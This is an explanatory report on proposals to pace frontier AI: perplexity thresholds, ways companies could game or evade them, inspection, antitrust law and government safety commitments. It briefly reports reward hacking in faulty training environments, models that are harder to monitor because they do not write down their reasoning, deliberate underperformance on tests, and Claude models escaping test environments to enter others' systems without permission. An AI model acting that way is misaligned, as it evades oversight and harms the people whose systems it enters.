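Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. Suppose a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386, 0.693 and 1.386, which average 1.040, and exp(1.040) is about 2.83. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it faced 2.83 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often report the average itself, 1.040 here, and call it log-perplexity or loss.

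In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. If so, testing how well a model predicts measures something close to the source of its other abilities. The test summarizes those abilities in one number and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks do. Developers can also run it before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well, which could give early warning of abilities nobody has tested for.

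Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on 22 November. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased November model was at 0.732, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Another step of the same size would bring OpenAI to about 0.70, so companies would have to agree on a limit soon to have one before those capabilities arrive.

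Eight days later, Altman and Brockman turned the measure into a proposal that laboratories agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Laboratories could loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman said the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they had not specified where to put the first limit, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

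Some staff at METR welcomed the disclosure. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric for many possible pacing schemes. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, doubted that perplexity was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than compute, because efficiency gains account for so much of the recent acceleration.

### Anthropic's answer

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December, twelve days after Pachocki's article. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he called the article valuable and responded "in kind" with Anthropic's own figures. Pachocki had acknowledged that publishing would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, so this is one of the better examples of a company matching a rival's disclosure of sensitive information.

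Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. Its best unreleased model, from November, scored 0.225. OpenAI's score of 0.732 doesn't show that Anthropic is far ahead, because OpenAI measured its loss on its own code, which Anthropic does not have, and scores depend heavily on the text used.

Perplexity scores also depend on how a model divides the text into tokens. In the example above, the model gave the whole passage a probability of 1/64. Suppose another model splits the same passage into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/8. The passage's probability is still 1/64, so the second model predicts the text equally well, but its perplexity is 8 instead of 2.83. Companies could remove this distortion by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would still need a common set of test passages.

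One of Kaplan's three objections to using loss as a limit is that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Anthropic compared loss with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
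| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz found the same weakness in OpenAI's own graph, where GPT-5.2 had barely better pretraining than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. A limit just below GPT-4's level would have missed most of the progress between the two models.

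One estimate of how much a cap would slow progress comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, which looked at reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the pace. Ivanov doubts that the result necessarily holds for them, since companies under a cap would put more effort into everything else. Still, halving the pace would be a large achievement, enough to cancel the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic.

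Kaplan also argues that companies could easily game the measure. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test passages drift away from what the model has learned. Any of these could worsen the loss without weakening the finished product. Customers don't choose models by their loss, so a bad score would have almost no effect on sales. By contrast, to make a model look worse on a broad capability index, the company would have to sell a worse model or lie about it.

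OpenAI's November model and GPT-6.2 Astra differ by less than 4% in loss, so a slightly worse score could hide a whole step of progress. Under a cap, researchers would worry that a model looks worse than it is, whereas they usually worry that test passages have leaked into the training data and made it look too good.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a model optimized heavily in a badly designed one can learn to pursue the score instead of the task. Anthropic links some recent incidents to faulty environments. It also compared four models that went through the later stages of training together, and found that scores for misaligned behaviour fell as the pretrained model grew stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10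 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is thin. Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness of being tested, which may partly explain its good behavior. Stronger pretraining also lets models do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan concedes this but replies that the monitoring models would improve too. Nobody has yet shown which effect is larger, and whether a cap on pretraining alone would make AI safer largely depends on that.

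*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites another of Anthropic's points, that companies could spend the time under a cap finding better ways to train models and might then jump ahead all at once when the cap rose.

The two companies disagree less than they seem to. Pachocki proposed limits that use loss "and other measurements". Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and also measure capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan would combine these measurements with Amodei's waiting period. The companies could begin by measuring each model on a common set of passages, without committing to a cap.

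### When the tests stop working

Any fixed threshold needs a test that still works when models reach it, and models are improving quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest measurements of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

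At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, so a test that could still challenge models in late 2027 would need tasks of around 270 hours. Each task would take a skilled person nearly seven working weeks, and METR needs people to attempt the tasks to know how long they take. A company's model could therefore pass a threshold of, say, 200 hours before anyone had built a test that could detect it.

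The other difficulty is that much of AI research has no set answers to check against. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Weak judgement may be what still prevents AI from taking over research, but judgement is hard to measure. A threshold based on coding alone could therefore stop a company too early, while one based on judgement would depend on experts who may disagree.

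An agreement could name a body to revise the tests and treat an out-of-date test as a reason to wait. Otherwise a company could continue because nobody could prove that it had passed the limit. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is less prone to going out of date because there is always more text to predict. But nobody has shown in advance which abilities appear at which score, so a fixed limit on perplexity would still be partly a guess.

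### What inspectors could see

Inspectors would have to detect a breach quickly, because the leading US companies are so closely matched that one might gain a lead over the others by cheating for three months. The timings here are rough judgements that assume inspectors have good access.

| Limit | How a company could cheat | What would reveal it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Split a run between sites, or label it as other work | Records that do not match the chips installed or the power used | During the run |
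| Dangerous-capability tests | Test half-heartedly, or train the model to do badly | Outsiders get more from the same model | Weeks, or months for laboratory trials |
| AI's share of research | Overstate what people did | Progress too fast for the reported share | Months |
| Waiting period | Use an unfinished model, or call a big advance a small one | Records of use, or an employee | Days |
| Perplexity | Worsen the score without weakening the product | A finished model far more capable than its loss suggests | After reinforcement learning, when the company has already passed the limit |

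Compute records can show how many chips ran and when, but they give much less information about what the chips were doing and no reliable measure of how capable the resulting model is. Even companies with small training runs can legitimately keep huge data centres busy with experiments, reinforcement learning and the production of synthetic data (text that models generate for training other models). An inspector would therefore have to examine the software to know whether a busy data centre was training a forbidden model.

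Governments could go further by registering advanced chips at sale, inspecting the buildings that house them, and requiring tamper-resistant records of how the chips are used. These measures would work best against very large training runs, but they would miss unregistered chips and could not detect a new training method that a few researchers had worked out. A treaty that limited only compute would therefore become weaker each time software improved, unless governments also restricted some research, which is much harder to police.

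Outside testing closes part of that gap because it examines the model itself. Embedded evaluators could run a perplexity test on passages the company had never seen, inspect the settings from the end of training, and compare the loss with the finished model's abilities. That comparison could expose the gaming Kaplan describes. The evaluators could not test a model the company had concealed, although compute records might show that something was missing.

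Evaluators could also check a company's compliance without revealing its secrets to rivals. A rival might accept METR's word that Anthropic was within the limit if it trusted METR and the limit was precise enough for a yes-or-no answer. For a waiting period, the evaluator would only have to confirm dates and uses, but a limit on the speed-up from AI would require the rival to accept a judgement about ambiguous evidence it could not see.

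No evaluator already has access to laboratories on both sides of an agreement between states, so checks would have to rely more on monitoring chips and buildings. American companies are ahead of Chinese developers, which gives the United States some time to detect a Chinese breach before it loses that lead. China would have no such margin if an American company cheated, so it would need faster warning.

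## Competition law

A safety agreement between AI companies looks more like a contract among competitors to hold back a product the more precisely it defines a limit and the better the companies can check that everyone keeps it. Courts and regulators that enforce competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, are deeply suspicious of such contracts.

In the United States the main rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The offence is the agreement itself, so companies that agree to a delay can commit it before any of them has delayed anything. The agreement doesn't have to be in writing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a Justice Department manual under which an understanding or "meeting of the minds" between two competitors is enough.

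An agreement to build less or release later is what lawyers call an output restriction. If every bakery in a town agreed to bake half as much bread, the price of a loaf would rise even if nobody had mentioned prices. A similar agreement among AI companies would mostly lower quality rather than raise prices. A subscriber would keep paying the same monthly fee for an older model, because no rival would offer a better one.

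### How a court would judge a joint slowdown

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification. These are mainly agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output.

A joint pause has the form of an output restriction, but a court might still hesitate to condemn it outright under the per se rule. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about limits on televised college football, the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn such limits outright. It applied the rule of reason instead because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some restraints. The NCAA, which governs college sports, still lost because the Court found that its limits did more harm than good. Courts may also avoid the per se rule when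 they have little experience with a type of arrangement, and a pause in AI development would be new to them.

AI companies could easily lose that way too, because only benefits to competition count. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, discusses an awkward precedent from 1978, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

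The usual case for pacing is that competition pushes each company to skimp on safety. The engineers lost with a very similar argument. Felstead sees some room to distinguish AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from these companies. A company might do better with a commercial argument, such as that customers will stop trusting all AI agents if one company's agents keep breaking into other people's computers. But that argument supports common safety tests better than it supports a delay.

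The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and a federal government friendly to the companies cannot stop them. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their damages. Suppose a court found that a joint slowdown had cost 50 million subscribers $1 a month each (5% of a $20 fee) for six months. Damages would total $300 million, or $900 million after tripling. The leading AI companies could pay that, but they would also face years of litigation and have to hand over internal messages.

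### From shared research to a joint pause

The legal risk depends much more on what companies promise each other than on how dangerous the technology is. The table sorts the main kinds of cooperation, following Felstead.

| Kind of cooperation | Risk under section 1 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A pause required by law | None | The companies are obeying the law |
| A pause that one company decides on alone | Very low | There is no agreement |
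| Testing each other's models, sharing incident reports, building models for safety tests | Low | The benefits would probably outweigh the harms |
| Writing technical standards through a standards body | Low | A statute guarantees the rule of reason |
| Exchanging information about unreleased models | Moderate | It may reveal release dates and other plans |
| Separate contracts with one auditor, whose findings can make every company pause | Considerable | One company's failed test stops another's product |
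| A contract to pause together | High | A court may condemn it outright |
| Agreeing on a minimum price for safer models, or on who serves which customers | Highest | Courts condemn these whatever the motive |

Companies might make the kinds of agreement in the last row of the table with good intentions. Courts would reject a deal between two laboratories not to undercut each other's prices, even if it was meant to help both afford safety research. They would also reject a deal to avoid duplicating work by giving one laboratory the business customers and the other the consumers.

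Information about unreleased models is harder to classify. OpenAI and Anthropic published their recent loss figures, so customers and investors saw them too. If the two companies exchanged the same figures privately, along with their training schedules, each would know how soon the other could release a stronger product, and that can reduce competition even if neither promises anything.

One of the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett described uses a mutual auditor, and part of that arrangement already exists. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI under separate agreements. If each agreement also required the company to pause when METR found a danger at the other, METR would be their mutual auditor. Felstead thinks the companies could then make a respectable argument that the rule of reason should apply, especially if the auditor were independent and its tests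 left no room for discretion.

A conditional commitment can become an agreement without a written contract. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. This is fairly safe legally as one company's statement of intent, but if rivals accepted the offer, a plaintiff could argue that they had made a deal. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, would also prove that an agreement existed.

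Competition law weakens contracts as a solution to the prisoner's dilemma. A contract helps only if a court will enforce it, and courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts. A company that broke its promise and raced ahead could argue in its defense that the promise had been unlawful from the start.

OpenAI once promised to stop competing with a careful rival and start assisting it. The company could have stopped competing on its own, but assisting the rival would have required the rival's consent. Felstead thinks that carrying out the whole promise might have created an illegal agreement to restrict output.

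### The subscribers' lawsuit

The September endorsements have already led to a lawsuit. Four paying users filed a proposed class action on 18 September, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and want to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide. They argue that a coordinated slowdown makes those subscriptions less valuable.

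The plaintiffs date most of the coordination to 12 September but say it began with the employees' petition in July. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to companies agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", a phrase the Associated Press quotes from the complaint. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also sees a danger in AI, which he said "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies controlled its safety.

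The main difficulty in a section 1 case is proving an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that companies do not violate section 1 merely by behaving alike, even if each is watching the others. Altman wrote "I agree with Dario", but none of the endorsements set terms. The July petition is even weaker evidence, because it asked the government to act. US courts have long allowed competitors to lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition.

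The plaintiffs could point to the later delays at OpenAI and Anthropic, but each company gave its own reasons. Such explanations now have legal value, so every company has an incentive to describe a slowdown as its own decision, even if a rival's example influenced it.

The suit could still be troublesome if the judge lets the plaintiffs demand internal documents. They would presumably want to know more about the private discussions Altman hinted at in September. None of the four companies had commented when the Associated Press reported the suit. News outlets do not seem to have reported any ruling since, so the suit's status in early December is uncertain.

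### The request for an exemption

Anthropic asked for legal clarity well before it called for a slowdown. In a 2024 submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, it asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination the law allowed. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that some senators had gone further earlier in 2026, securing a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill. That evidently did not settle the matter, because the companies were still asking in the autumn.

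In his September essay, Amodei wanted the US government to mediate safety talks between laboratories "or at least enable" them. He wrote that officials would not have to attend but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This exemption would go further than Amodei's waiver by letting companies agree to a slowdown as well as discuss one.

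"Moat-digging" means protecting an established business from challengers. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had already made a similar accusation. On 15 September he said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. According to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he thought the regulations would keep new competitors out. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. In *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Law360 took him to be questioning the companies' sincerity.

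Ferguson makes a good point about combining a joint slowdown with regulation. Companies that agree to hold back their products usually lose customers to outsiders, which limits the damage they can do. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI slowed down by themselves, Meta could take their customers. Regulation that also held back Meta and smaller companies would remove that limit. Training is also very expensive, so a joint slowdown could save the companies a lot of money while subscribers kept paying. A cartel could make the same request, though none of this shows that the safety concerns are insincere.

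The antitrust agencies probably won't take a more generous view than the White House. A Supreme Court decision left the FTC as beholden to the president as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took direct control of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in mid-2026 without a formal announcement, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. Congress does not look much easier to persuade. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate under an exemption.

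### Whether the companies need one

The best argument for an exemption is that antitrust law is strictest about the kind of cooperation that might reduce the risk most. Under current law, a company's lawyers cannot promise that a judge will treat a joint pause differently from an ordinary cartel. Felstead opposes any general exemption for AI companies but wants a narrow mechanism for safety coordination, with conditions that stop companies from using it to hide collusion.

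Others think existing law leaves enough room for joint safety work. Altman partly took this position when he said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start providing confidence in its safety. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can do more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

Most of the antitrust experts whose anonymous answers appeared in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) on 17 November agreed that no exemption was necessary. The most common view was that the agencies should issue guidance and leave the statute alone. One expert wanted "prompt (!)" replies to companies that ask about a particular plan, and warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that the agencies could lawfully weigh safety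 against competition, given the engineers' case, and feared that doing so would open antitrust law to every other social goal. A third preferred direct regulation of AI, because the major developers had shown that their incentives would not protect the public.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a "ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks for use until better leadership arrives in Washington. If an exemption would shelter a cartel, one remedy is for government officials to supervise the talks by setting the agenda, keeping a record and stopping any discussion of prices or release dates.

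Government supervision of a joint pause would need a legal basis. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had defended their price-fixing partly by saying that officials knew about it and went along with it. An official's presence would make collusion less likely but would not make the pause legal.

### What each legal route would protect

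| Route | What it would protect | What it would leave exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Review letter from the Justice Department, or an FTC advisory opinion | One specific plan, from action by that agency for now | Suits by states and customers, or a change of mind |
| New guidelines from both agencies | Testing and research, and perhaps some pauses | The same suits, since guidelines do not bind courts |
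| Standards body | Common tests and definitions | A side agreement on when to release models |
| Existing statute on joint research | Research and testing under a contract | Limits on output |
| Defense Production Act | Voluntary agreements that the president approves | Anything the president will not approve |
| New statute on sharing information | Warnings and help with risks from models | A promise to stop |
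| New statute requiring a pause | Everything the law orders | Extra restrictions that companies add themselves |

A review letter is the quickest way for a company to learn the Justice Department's view of a plan. The company describes the plan, and the department replies that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even a favourable reply states only the department's present intention. Felstead suggests that AI companies had not asked for a letter by 2025 partly because they feared the third reply, which would leave them no better informed and might attract an investigation.

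In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The guidelines had included "safety zones" for agreements that were very unlikely to do harm. One covered companies with no more than 20% of a market between them, and another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could replace it. Such zones would be of little use for a pacing agreement, which works best when it includes every company near the frontier and so leaves no independent effort. In 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance, and several submissions asked them to protect safety work by AI companies.

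The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers more certainty. Congress first passed it in 1984 because it feared that antitrust suits were holding back American technology. The Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research and standards work. Companies that notify the government of such work are also liable only for actual damages, instead of triple damages. A joint programme to design tests for dangerous capabilities would probably qualify, but the Act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, provided that they are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

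Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar law, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, which would protect companies that exchange information or assistance to deal with a risk from a frontier model. The institute also proposes letting the agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The Act's protection would suit the warnings that members of the Frontier Model Forum are supposed to give each other, but it is doubtful that "assistance" could include a joint pause.

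Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows the president to consult industry and approve voluntary agreements that help provide for national defence, and it gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Felstead mentions it only as a subject for further research, but it comes closest to the supervised talks that critics of an exemption want. Using it would require no new law, but the president would have to want the slowdown, and Trump has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

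### The same agreement in Europe

The European Union's equivalent of section 1 is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Its list of forbidden agreements includes those that limit "technical development", which describes a joint slowdown almost exactly. But companies can defend any agreement if it contributes to better products or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and does not eliminate competition.

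Two decisions by the European Commission suggest how it might apply that test. In 1999 it accepted an agreement among makers of washing machines to stop producing their least efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefits. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. A slowdown that made AI safer would be more like the washing-machine agreement, but if every frontier company took part, they would have trouble showing that enough competition remained. The EU's separate exemption for joint research would not help, because it excludes agreements to limit output.

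### Barrier, deterrent or excuse

Antitrust law is only a minor obstacle to shared safety research and testing. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption, and the Forum's members exchange jailbreaks. But lawyers took part in the Forum's long talks over what to share, so legal caution may have made the work slower and narrower than necessary.

Uncertainty about competition law is a bigger deterrent when cooperation involves sharing information about unreleased models, agreeing on common thresholds or giving one auditor power over several companies. Felstead believes that fear of legal exposure is keeping companies from deeper cooperation, though the evidence is mostly companies' own statements. Companies could test this claim with little effort by sending the Justice Department a detailed plan for a shared auditor and publishing the reply.

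Competition law is a barrier to a binding agreement among the leading companies to limit how fast they develop AI. The same barrier would apply to the limits on superintelligence that Altman and Brockman proposed in November if companies made them binding on each other, and to Amodei's waiting period if companies adopted it by contract instead of under a statute.

A company is making an excuse if it cites competition law as a reason not to delay its own models or admit outside evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic have done both without an exemption. But one company's delay reduces the risk much less than a joint delay would, and under current US law companies cannot sign a contract to delay together without legal risk.

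## Commitments signed with governments, and whether they were kept

Companies that cannot safely sign a contract with each other can each make the same promise to a government on the same day. This carries much less legal risk, because no company has agreed with a rival to hold back a product. It has also produced many more signatures than private talks. The leading AI companies signed four main agreements of this kind between July 2023 and November 2026.

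A government can bring together people who might not otherwise meet. On 29 September 2026, Musk, Zuckerberg, Amodei and Huang all attended a White House lunch. A government also attracts publicity, so a company that breaks its promise embarrasses a head of government as well as itself. And it can threaten to legislate, which no rival company can do. When President Biden announced the first set of promises in July 2023, his administration said it was also preparing an executive order and would seek legislation.

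President Trump's threats were harder to interpret. In June 2026 he signed an order under which the government could vet the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before their release. Developers could decline to take part, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday, and less than two weeks earlier Trump had postponed a ceremony because he feared that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead. Yet his administration also forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks that summer. A company could reasonably conclude that this government might suddenly restrict one of its products but was unlikely to pass a general law. Signing a voluntary agreement is then an easy way to stay on good terms with the government.

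| Agreement | Host | Companies | Main duties | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | United States | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | Test models before release, protect their weights, share information about risks, help people recognize AI-generated content | None |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Britain and South Korea, in Seoul | 16 at first, 20 later | Publish a safety framework, and hold back any model whose risks cannot be contained | February 2025, for the framework |
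| White House Accord, September 2026 | United States | 6 | Internal controls, internal and outside checks on them, board oversight | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, added in December |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | France | 9, alongside 9 governments | Disclose risks, support outside evaluation, be able to shut models down, share warnings of incidents | None |

None of the four includes a penalty.

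### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of commitments on 21 July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The eight commitments covered only models more powerful than any on the market in July 2023. Some were so vague that a company could hardly break them. One was to invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights, but it didn't specify how much security would be enough. Another was to prioritize research on the risks AI poses to society.

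The promise to share information was more concrete, because the companies agreed to set up or join a forum for developing common safety standards. Four of them founded the Frontier Model Forum five days later, but its members didn't sign an agreement on what to tell each other until March 2025.

The companies meant the 2023 commitments to last until regulations covered much the same issues. This plan did not account for a new president who wanted less regulation. In March 2025, after Trump took office, a watchdog group noticed that Anthropic had removed the commitments from its website. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them and would make this clearer. It may well have been sincere, but by then no official was interested in checking whether it kept them.

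At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies accepted more demanding duties. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

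This promise is the closest any of the four agreements comes to a commitment to stop, and it applies whatever competitors do. Its weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. Companies with very different tolerance for risk could therefore all keep the promise, and a company about to break it could move its threshold.

### How Zuckerberg came to draft the Accord

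The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 came 17 days after Amodei's call for a slowdown, but its wording came mostly from Zuckerberg, the slowdown's main opponent. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported his role, and *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) describes the sequence of events. The idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch, where Huang helped gather support. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text.

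Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch too, but neither company signed.

The opening declaration reflects Zuckerberg's view. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the signatories believe that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Zuckerberg had said almost the same thing two weeks earlier when he explained why Meta would not join a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had argued the opposite, that individual responsibility is not enough when companies are racing, but he also signed the document.

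The signatories accepted what the text calls "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
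3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

Banks use a similar arrangement, and it is a sensible way to catch mistakes. The reference to hacking also reflects recent events. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links it to disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents of their own.

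The weak point is that the internal team and the outside auditor, in the second and third layers, check whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose one company plans to review every action its agents take on the internet, and another plans to review one in a thousand. If each does what it planned, both pass. A company whose ambitious controls sometimes fail could get a worse report than one with weak controls that always work.

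### What Amodei asked for and what he got

Amodei had wanted embedded evaluators. The Accord only requires a company to "partner with" an auditor or evaluator, and the third layer sets no minimum for what the evaluator may see, how long the work must last or how much the public will learn. OpenAI took advantage of this in November, when it claimed to have fulfilled the Accord with evaluators who had less access than Altman had promised. A weak agreement can therefore do some harm by giving a company an easier standard than the one it had set for itself.

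He had also wanted common safety standards. The signatories did not agree on any at the time, but as a start, they agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. His limits on the rate of progress and the negotiations with authoritarian governments are missing.

Amodei and Zuckerberg both described the Accord to reporters as "a start". Zuckerberg hoped the whole industry would join it, while Amodei presumably meant that it left out most of his plan. Amodei probably signed because refusing would have lost Anthropic its place in the meetings on standards and gained it nothing. Zuckerberg's draft, his seat beside the Speaker and an administration that already agreed with him gave him more influence than Anthropic got from its technical lead, its evidence about risk and public endorsements from three rivals.

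### The dates announced in December

The Accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December, the six companies met members of the administration's AI task force, and the White House then published dates for the companies to carry out the Accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five steps.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own that watches over the safety of models |
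| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated roadmap for building technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping the Accord |

These dates are an improvement, because anyone will be able to ask on 1 January whether Meta or SpaceX has hired an auditor. But hiring an auditor on time shows little about safety. No auditor has a deadline for finishing any work. The deadline for hiring auditors also falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards they will apply, and each company's standards are internal, so the six sets may have little in common. The companies promised only to "aim" for the board meeting, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI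 task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Some companies have already done most of this. Anthropic and OpenAI were using outside evaluators before the meeting, and OpenAI already had a safety committee on its foundation's board. Meeting the dates will take more work for a company such as Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker and has had less reason to set these things up.

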